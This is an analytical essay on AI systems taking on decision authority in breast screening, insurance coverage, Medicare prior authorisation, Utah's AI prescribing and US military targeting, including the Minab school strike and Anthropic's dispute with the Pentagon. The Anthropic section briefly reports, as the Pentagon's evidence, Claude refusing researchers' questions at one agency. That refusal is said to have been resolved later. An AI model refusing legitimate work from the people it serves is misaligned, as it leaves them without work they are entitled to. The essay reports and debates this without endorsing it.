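In traditional breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Breast radiologists are scarce, so a Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need two readers. According to Lund University, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

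*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026), published in January, reports the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with double reading (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026), or about 82 women against 93. The trial was designed to show that the AI method was not meaningfully worse, and it did. The difference of 11 women is too small to show that AI was better at preventing interval cancers.

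Standard reading found 73.8% of the cancers, and screening with AI found a significantly larger share, epocrates reports. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer got a false alarm. The amount of reading fell by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram, so the number of readings per 100 women would fall from 200 to 112. If every woman had at least one reader, only about 12 in 100 had two.

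Radiologists kept the right to call women back for more tests, but most images no longer got a second radiologist's independent opinion. A radiologist who reads a low-scoring mammogram alone can disagree with the software, but he has to spot a cancer that it rated unlikely, and nobody else will look if he misses it. He would find it easier to disagree if he could send any image to a second reader, which would take a few minutes of a colleague's time.

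Whoever chooses the cut-off score can shift authority, as the manager could with the booking agent's threshold. The trial tested only one way of sorting the images, so its results would no longer be a safe guide if a health service short of radiologists raised the cut-off until only 5 women in 100 had two readers. The trial also tested the sorting and the marks together, so nobody can tell from it how much of the improvement came from the marks alone.

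### nH Predict and the length of a stay

An older woman who breaks her hip may need several weeks in a nursing facility after she leaves hospital. Americans who are 65 or over or disabled can receive their public insurance, Medicare, through a private Medicare Advantage plan. If she has one of these plans, the insurer decides how long to pay for her stay. UnitedHealth, the parent company of one such insurer, has used a tool called nH Predict to forecast how long a patient will stay. The forecast takes account of the patient's cognition, mobility and ability to manage daily activities.

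The families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth in 2023. They allege that the tool overrode doctors' decisions and led the insurer to stop paying for care that patients still needed. Lawsuits also allege that staff had to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool forecast.

If that target existed and applied to each patient, it left staff almost no room for judgement. For a forecast of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. Staff could not have added a day to any stay forecast to last under 100 days. If the target applied to the average of an employee's cases, the employee could have kept one patient longer only by sending others home sooner.

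UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum, which owns the tool's developer, disputes the account. Its spokesperson told Becker's (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*) that qualified physicians, not AI, decide what is medically necessary, and that it is false to say the company uses the tool to refuse coverage. Optum describes nH Predict as a guide that it shares with a patient's carers and the facility to help plan her recovery.

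Optum says a physician signs every refusal, but the forecast could still determine most of them if employees were punished for departing from it. The plaintiffs have yet to prove that they were. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over some or all of the documents the plaintiffs had requested in six of seven categories. These include the performance reviews and pay records of care coordinators and medical directors, which should show whether anyone lost a bonus or a job over a long stay. The judge refused the request for the tool's source code, which seems a smaller loss to the plaintiffs because the code would show how the tool makes forecasts, not what happened to employees who ignored them.

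The judge also noted a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using nH Predict and its developer, naviHealth. The finding does not establish that the tool caused the increase, because the company may have changed other rules in the same years. It also does not show which refusals were wrong. The March order decided which documents the plaintiffs may see and did not rule on the allegations.

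### Medicare's WISeR model

Most older Americans who are not in a private plan have original Medicare, in which the government pays doctors directly and has seldom required them to get approval first. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began testing a different approach in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, is due to last six years and covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections in the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) estimates that about 207,500 people in the six states had at least one of the planned services in 2024.

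Each state has one technology company that reviews requests with the help of AI. A doctor sends in the patient's records, and the company is supposed to answer within 72 hours. A licensed clinician must review the case before the company can refuse. If the company approves, Medicare will generally pay. If it refuses, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with another clinician. She can also treat the patient anyway and appeal when Medicare denies the claim. If a doctor treats a patient without submitting a request, the same company reviews the case before she is paid.

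The regional contractors that process Medicare's claims still approve or deny each one. But they must follow the company's decision, according to *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026), a legal opinion from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. This puts them in a weaker position than Aghion and Tirole's principal, who can always reverse her adviser.

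The company's own clinician can overrule the AI, and early figures from Texas suggest that this happens. About 62% of requests there were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Physicians thus approved about 22 of every 38 requests that failed at first, or more than half. This is some evidence against the worry that clinicians merely sign what the software proposes, but it is also a poor record for the first screening. The figures cover a short period in one state, and other companies' clinicians may behave differently.

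CMS pays the companies a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group suing CMS for records, puts the share at up to 20%. In *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the programme, puts it at up to 25% and reports that CMS's actuary warned of an incentive to deny as many claims as possible.

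Suppose a company is paid 20% of the savings from care it refuses, and it reviews a $1,000 injection. It earns $200 if it refuses and the refusal stands, and nothing if it approves. Poor scores for speed and accuracy cut payments by only 5 to 10%, according to documents that EFF (2026) obtained, so it would still earn at least $180. It earns nothing if the patient wins an appeal, but this deters wrongful refusals only if patients appeal. KFF notes that CMS also audits decisions and can remove a company from the programme, which is probably the stronger deterrent.

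For doctors and patients, the main burden of disputing a refusal is time. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington state who could not walk because of back pain. The company took three weeks to refuse his steroid injection, and he needed another four to get it approved. Patients who are not disputing anything can lose time too. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) reports that Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, spent ten hours on the road for an injection that used to take one trip.

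### WISeR's first months

The programme has reduced the use of the services it covers. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared changes in the six states with those elsewhere, which helps to separate WISeR's effect from national trends. In the first half of 2026, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other covered services by 19.5% relative to the other states, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that did not yet need approval, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the declines.

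Neprash says the study cannot show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The fall in use may also be larger than the number of requests the companies refused, because some doctors may have stopped offering an injection to avoid the paperwork, and some patients may have given up. A reviewer can therefore affect decisions about people whose records it never receives.

Many of the early problems had little to do with the quality of the AI's judgement. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all. Innovaccer, in Ohio, missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. According to EFF, Innovaccer had told CMS before the launch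 that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, so it would have had formal authority over those requests without using it.

CMS's letter to Virtix Health, in Washington state, addressed the decisions more directly by questioning the company's pattern of refusals. EFF found that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. CMS later made the company submit a plan to correct its missed deadlines, but Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) points out that this action concerned Virtix's operations, not the accuracy of its AI. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in the state, published by Senator Cantwell's office in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, hospitals reported waits of four to eight weeks for approval alone, whereas the whole process,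 including the procedure, had previously taken about two weeks. The senator opposes WISeR and the hospitals have to do its paperwork, so neither is a neutral source, but CMS's own letters also describe long delays.

CMS plans to exempt doctors whose requests nearly always succeed. This would return discretion to the doctors who seem to need the least checking. It would also give doctors a reason not to request treatment in borderline cases, because they could lose the exemption if the request were refused.

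### The dispute over WISeR's legal standing

American agencies must send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and Congress can vote to cancel them. CMS's parent department did not send the notice that set up WISeR. It argued that the notice was only guidance, that taking part in its models was voluntary and that WISeR did not change Medicare's coverage requirements.

GAO disagreed in May 2026. It noted that companies volunteer to be reviewers, but doctors in the six states cannot avoid the reviews if they want Medicare to pay for these services. It concluded that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the contractors to the companies. GAO cited a 1982 case about home health agencies, in which a federal court held that changing the decision-maker can affect people's rights even if the criteria stay the same. The companies also use different methods from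 the contractors, and CMS pays them differently. GAO did not find that the companies make wrong decisions, and said the effect on coverage was still unclear.

GAO has the better argument about authority. Deciding what is "medically necessary" takes a good deal of judgement, and the Texas figures show that two reviews of the same requests under the same criteria can reach very different results.

The opinion did not stop the programme, but it allowed Democrats to seek a quick vote on cancelling the notice. On 16 July the Senate refused by 50 votes to 46 to take the matter up. Olsen reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (2026) that the vote followed party lines. Yet in June the Republican-led House appropriations committee had approved by voice vote an amendment banning federal spending on WISeR, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior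 Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). That spending bill stalled, and Hanson notes that the temporary law Congress passed instead left WISeR running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill could still end the programme. Meanwhile, CMS intends to add more services.

### Prescribing in stages in Utah

WISeR gave its reviewers their full powers at the start, before some of their software worked. Utah is moving more slowly in giving AI the authority to prescribe. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, but those renewals continue a treatment that a clinician chose. Nolla's system chooses the initial treatment itself, from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.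 *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes three stages of oversight.

| Patients | What the physician does | What an objection can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Stops it before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Changes a treatment the patient may have started |
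| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Changes treatment for patients in the sample, and may reveal a fault that affects others |

In Fama and Jensen's terms, the physician first ratifies the AI's decisions and later only monitors them. It becomes harder for her to overrule the AI at each stage. At first she can withhold her approval, but later she has to find the patient and tell him to stop using a cream he has already paid for. At any stage, the patient can ignore the prescription and pay to see a doctor.

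The first 100 patients are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the physician found no serious errors among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients with no serious errors, the upper limit would be about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, where most bad choices are easy to reverse, but for a drug that can damage the liver, it would leave up to about 6 in every 1,000 patients at risk.

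The weekly sample is better at finding repeated faults than single ones. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, two of them wrong, and the physician checks 20 at random. She will miss both errors in about four weeks out of five. If the same fault lasts ten weeks, she has a nearly nine in ten chance of seeing it at least once, but by then about 20 patients will have had the wrong treatment.

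In Utah, physicians check prescriptions the AI has issued, while under Medicare's WISeR model, clinicians must check refusals. Both arrangements make sense because each targets the error more likely to hurt a patient, a bad prescription in Utah and a wrongful refusal in WISeR. But checking only prescriptions would miss patients whom the AI wrongly turned away, such as someone whose rash was not acne but still needed a doctor's attention.

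Patient numbers are a convenient way to mark the stages, but they measure experience rather than quality, so a system could gain authority at its hundredth patient even if its choices were poor. How often the physician changes the system's choices would be a better test, provided she reads them. A major software update would be a good reason to return to the first stage.

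## Command authority in armed forces

Command authority is the right to give orders that others have a legal duty to obey. A military court can imprison a soldier for disobeying a lawful order, whereas a nurse who ignores a doctor's instruction can be dismissed by the hospital. Each order also comes from a named commander. Even under mission command, in which a commander sets the aim and subordinates choose the method, it should be possible to find out who ordered what.

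American doctrine makes military commanders responsible for decisions to strike targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Karen Gibson used to direct intelligence at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. She believes a commander, not a machine or a software engineer, will ultimately answer for a strike, Military Times reports. But commanders who approve strikes rely on work that many other people, and now software, have already done.

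### From intelligence to strike

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes six phases in the American targeting cycle. The table lists them beside the functions of the Maven Smart System, a software platform that Palantir built for the Pentagon. Most of the details about Maven come from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

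| Phase | What people do | What Maven can do |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | The commander states what the attack should achieve | Suggest courses of action |
| Target development | Analysts and targeting officers confirm that each site is a lawful target and set priorities | Combine data, mark objects in images, help to build and rank the list |
| Capabilities analysis | Planners match weapons to targets | Rank the available forces by time, distance and fuel |
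| Commander's decision | The commander approves targets and assigns forces | Show the options on one screen |
| Planning and execution | Crews prepare and launch | Transmit the order |
| Assessment | Analysts judge the damage | Show drone and satellite images of the result |

Much of the time Maven saves comes from joining these phases. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the work used to require eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to another by hand. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalled that his staff spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Centcom's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A user can now select an object that the software has marked with a yellow box, compare the aircraft or ships that could hit it, and order the strike from the same screen.

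Accounts differ on how much the software ranks. CSIS describes an algorithm that ranks the forces available for a strike. Military Times reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, also helps to rank the targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for attacking them. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Claude only scans and summarises documents, but that Maven itself can suggest targets. If a commander works down a ranked list of targets until the missiles run out, whatever produced the ranking has considerable real authority over which sites survive.

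With Maven's help, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before, and argues that the platform speeds up decisions without making them less rigorous. That is true only if people still check targets as carefully as they used to. Even if they do, more strikes will produce more mistakes. If one target record in 500 is badly out of date and nobody notices, a force that hits 100 targets a day will make such a mistake about once every five days, while one that hits 1,000 will make about two a day.

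### The school in Minab

On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, a school day and the first day of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Just Security reported in March that the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first missile and phoned their parents to collect them, and that a second missile then hit that room. It reported three missiles in total. A later Los Angeles Times report, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, puts the total at two.

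The death toll also differs by source. The later Los Angeles Times report gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while the newspaper's June report gave nearly 200, including an estimated 120 children. Iranian authorities put the total at 175 or more, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran*. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* gives an Iranian range of 168 to 180 and quotes a journalist who said nobody had independently confirmed it. On any of these figures, the strike caused the worst harm to civilians of any American operation in decades.

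The school was not a lawful target, although the Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base next door was. The school building had once belonged to that base, but between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off, took down the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. A 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Some pupils were children of Guard officers and others came from local families, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

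### How the mistake survived

The Defense Intelligence Agency's database still listed the school as part of the base. In 2019, an analyst wrote a note about the changes, but the analyst's software had no connection to the database that planners use to develop targets. Other staff reviewed the building several times in later years, but nobody updated the record. The database dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in changes. Government auditors reported in 2020 that it could not meet current needs, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

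In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to settle the target list. Planners entered the old record into Maven along with those of other sites, and the school was among the recommended targets for the first day. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing such lists, including assessing how each target served the operation's aims, but much of that work now took several minutes.

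Some Centcom staff relied on Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, officials told Bloomberg in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government has the main responsibility for the quality of the data, but said people who use such tools often have a different idea of what the tools do. The check was therefore missed, because some staff expected the software to do it while Palantir thought it was the staff's job. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, which has already caught some anomalies.

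Target vetting is one of two human checks that might also have helped. In vetting, officials review new images and any disagreement about what a site is. Vetting is optional under military doctrine, but a former senior intelligence official called skipping it for the opening day of a campaign "unthinkable". Centcom did vet targets before the war, but the school stayed on the target list.

The other check was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm. The Pentagon had expanded these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut them by about 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. No one on the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of planning. If each review takes half an hour, one person would need about twelve working weeks to check 1,000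 targets, and ten people would need a little over one week. Officials are unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about the school, although the team's job included mapping the civilian surroundings of targets and the school had a website.

### Human error, reliance on AI or haste

Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed human error. The military chose the base in advance from a list that people had compiled over decades, whereas it uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Analysts missed changes in satellite images, as well as public information about the school that a simple internet search could have revealed. This account convincingly explains where the mistake came from, but it explains less well why nobody caught it in the final days of planning. Albergotti also wrote in March, months before officials described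 how staff had relied on Maven.

Those officials gave over-reliance on AI as one of several causes. Just Security had already raised the possibility that Maven passed on the old classification with "a false aura of analytical confidence". Anyone who sees a site on a polished map that combines over 150 sources may well assume that at least one is recent. However, the officials spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot check their judgement that people "relied too much" on AI. Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. These figures do not settle the matter either, because they measure how well Maven recognises objects such as lorries and do not show whether anyone asked it to compare old and new pictures of a building.

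A third explanation is political haste. The order for a massive first day of attacks left less time to examine each target. The Intercept (2026) cites the monitoring group Airwars, which found that forces attacked far more sites in the war's first days than in any recent American or Israeli campaign. It also quotes Hegseth boasting of "No stupid rules of engagement", but he said this two days after the strike, so it is better evidence of his attitude than of the instructions planners had received. Haste cannot explain why the record had been wrong for years. The cuts to the civilian-harm teams are also a political cause. Nothing reported so far suggests that Hegseth made them because he expected AI to do the work, so they are an alternative explanation to AI, not an effect of it.

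All three explanations can be true. The outdated record made the mistake possible, and misplaced trust and lack of time made it harder to catch. Correcting the record would almost certainly have saved the school. A slower process would have helped only if someone had used the extra time to look at a recent picture. The investigation could show how much each cause mattered if it found out how long each reviewer spent on the Minab entry and whether anyone asked for a recent picture.

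Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered that investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead it. The investigators submitted their report in April, and Cooper promised Congress transparency in May. In July, President Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. By early December 2026, the Pentagon had not published the report.

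### The duty to verify a target

Under the laws of war, people who plan or approve an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile the strike with this duty, because the building could not move and commercial satellites had photographed the changes. Targeting officers, military lawyers and the commander all share the duty, so none of them can avoid responsibility just by blaming the intelligence agency that supplied the record.

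A failure to verify is not automatically a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, though the United States has not joined it. Just Security doubts that a prosecutor could prove either if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school. It considers dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to show that someone knew or should have known of a duty and neglected it, but not that they meant to hit a school. That person would be hard to identify, because several people reviewed the building over the years and each may have thought that updating the database was someone else's job.

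Other lawyers take a stricter view. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent or recklessness, and that this failure was so obvious that either would be hard to deny. In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in another strike the same day. It concluded that the failure in Minab "went beyond negligence". The finding is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* points out, but international courts could eventually use it. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. A White House spokeswoman responded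 that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

In a letter on Just Security, some lawyers object to such conclusions altogether. They criticise an earlier letter for suggesting a possible war crime without considering the operational context or the reasons for choosing the target. They have a point, since outsiders do not know what the commander saw, but the Pentagon could supply much of that context by publishing its report. The analyst's 2019 note is also limited evidence of intent, because it shows that someone in the military had the right information but not that the people who approved the strike knew about it.

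### An approval with less behind it

The strike would probably satisfy a rule that a person must approve every attack. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the commander kept formal authority over each target, including the right to remove it from the list. But nobody can personally investigate 1,000 sites in a few days. Approving that many is reasonable only if other people have checked them first, and in this case fewer people were available to check them and they had less time.

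Adding more approvals would not necessarily have helped. If five reviewers work independently and each catches 80% of bad targets, only about one bad target in 3,000 will get past all five. But if they all read the same outdated record, it can mislead them all. Just Security makes a similar point about the military lawyer, whose review would have missed the error if it relied on the agency's old classification. For extra approvals to be useful, at least one reviewer needs a separate source, such as last month's satellite image, and the right to hold up the strike until someone has looked at that source.

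Maven may have had some of the real authority over the school's place on the first day's list, but the belief that the school was a military building came from people who had classified it years earlier, when they were right. The choice of the school still depended on that classification in 2026, although nobody had consciously renewed it.

### A vendor's power to refuse

Palantir maintains that checking the data was the Pentagon's job. Anthropic wanted a say in what the Pentagon could do with its model, Claude. It was the first leading AI company to put models on the military's classified networks, and in July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract. In September 2025, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for any lawful use. Anthropic said in its court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it agreed to drop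 all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Neither side gave way, and in early March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The label bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The war continued, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by 11 March American forces had hit 5,500 targets using a version of Maven that ran partly on Claude.

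The Pentagon's argument is about reliability in battle, where people could die if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would break its terms. An officer whose subordinate refuses an order can ask why, replace him and have him court-martialled, but if a model refuses, she can only reword the request or find another tool. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later resolved the refusals in the record, which weakens the example but does not rule out further refusals.

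Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's demand. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he argues that current AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepts that the military, not private firms, must make operational decisions, and says the two exceptions concern broad areas of use. The company also argues that the government punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

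Amodei's distinction works less well when people disagree about what a restriction covers, because a vendor that decides whether a particular operation falls under it is taking part in an operational decision. The Pentagon's alternative, "any lawful use", also has a weakness, because it leaves the Pentagon's own lawyers to judge, at least at first, what is lawful. Neither of Anthropic's restrictions would have protected the school in Minab. People approved that strike, so it was not fully autonomous, and nobody has established whether Claude had any part in it.

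The courts have split over the two designations. In August 2026, a federal judge in California struck down the one made under a law on the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a system, and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a law that covers "any person". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority reasoned that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. The majority's reasoning is close to Park's idea of stacked delegation, in which the vendor has already set limits that the user cannot change.

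The majority's reasoning about where power lies is persuasive, since training does shape what a model will do for a commander, but it is less persuasive as a reason for this penalty. The Pentagon could have ended its own contract, as any customer can, without barring other companies from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Yet the court accepted that no milder measure would have been enough.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Vincent (2026) had reported in September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic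 by October*, that the Pentagon was close to moving its classified work to other models.

Changing vendors may not free the Pentagon from limits on how it uses AI. OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon prohibit mass domestic surveillance and using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits seem similar to the two that Anthropic kept, so their content alone does not explain why the Pentagon designated Anthropic and signed with OpenAI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that the Pentagon will never again depend on a single model. If one model refuses an officer's request, another may accept it, but not if every vendor prohibits the same use.

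## When human control is meaningful

Hospitals, insurers, firms and armed forces often require a person to approve what an AI system proposes. But a person can approve a proposal without making the decision themselves, as when receptionists approve an AI booking agent's refusals within seconds. Such approvals can lack "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

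### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) complain that many people endorsed the phrase "meaningful human control" although engineers and policy-makers had no detailed account of what it required. They propose two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. Testing for it means asking how the system would behave if the facts were different, such as whether it would detect children at the target and hold back, as its commander would want. A good record does not prove that a system tracks the right reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies and did very well, but only because most of the wolves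 stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

*Tracing* means that at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. The same person must meet both requirements, so the condition fails if programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Something similar happened before the Minab strike, when some staff and the software's vendor each left it to the other to spot old intelligence.

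On this account, meaningful control takes more than having a person "in the loop", but it does not always require someone to approve each action. A commander who understands an autonomous weapon could control it by using it only where it behaves as intended. A decision can also be under meaningful human control and still be wrong, as when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack and is guilty of it.

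The conditions apply to systems, but the tracking test also works for the person who approves. Suppose the father's request had mentioned that he was coughing up blood. The receptionist makes the decision if she would have noticed and stopped the refusal, but not if she would have clicked "approve" anyway. In that case, the hospital may still meaningfully control the agent through a manager who understands and tests it, but then the manager makes the decision, and the hospital should stop telling patients that reception did.

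One weakness is that the conditions do not specify whose reasons count or how reliably a system must respond to them. The manager wants a short waiting list and the daughter wants an early scan, so they could accept both conditions and still disagree about whether the agent meets them.

### Military standards

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, uses a different phrase. According to First Amendment Watch, the 2023 version says that designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement covers what the weapon allows, not whether anyone actually exercises judgment. It also does not specify how much judgment is needed. That flexibility is sensible up to a point, since a ship's defences against missiles may have only seconds to respond, but it lets the Pentagon decide what is appropriate.

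The directive's testing rules may support tracking more than that sentence does. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) describes procedures to ensure that weapons function as intended, operate within a limited area and allow people to stop an attack. He was worried about the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed in early September, and the new version was still not public late that month, according to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*.

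The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the document describes a future move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future.

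Countries have tried to agree on a standard in Geneva, under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. In September 2026 a group of government experts finished three years of work with a report that requires "control and human judgment", whereas earlier drafts had put human judgment first. According to an observer's account in OhmyNews, *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, Egypt objected to the change because a state might claim to comply by fitting a safety device to the machine. The United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea supported the new word order. Ireland and Norway then had a sentence added saying that, however control is exercised, people must judge what measures the laws of war require and carry them out.

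The added sentence is valuable, but the experts also made cuts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the final text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These references would have helped people check whether a weapon meets the tracking and tracing conditions. Segye Ilbo relays a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that the negotiators also dropped a rule requiring a person to review targets chosen by AI before an attack. However, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair told that later meeting that the group's report still requires people to be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects.

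Another dispute concerned what a commander must choose personally. The experts' definition excludes some weapons that attack a "specific group of targets". Pakistan feared that this could include everyone who matches a profile, such as people in uniform carrying weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair answered that the attackers must have determined the group themselves, for example a particular formation. A category from which the machine picks its own targets does not qualify. This distinction is useful because a commander who has identified a formation knows what he is attacking, but may not if he has only approved a profile.

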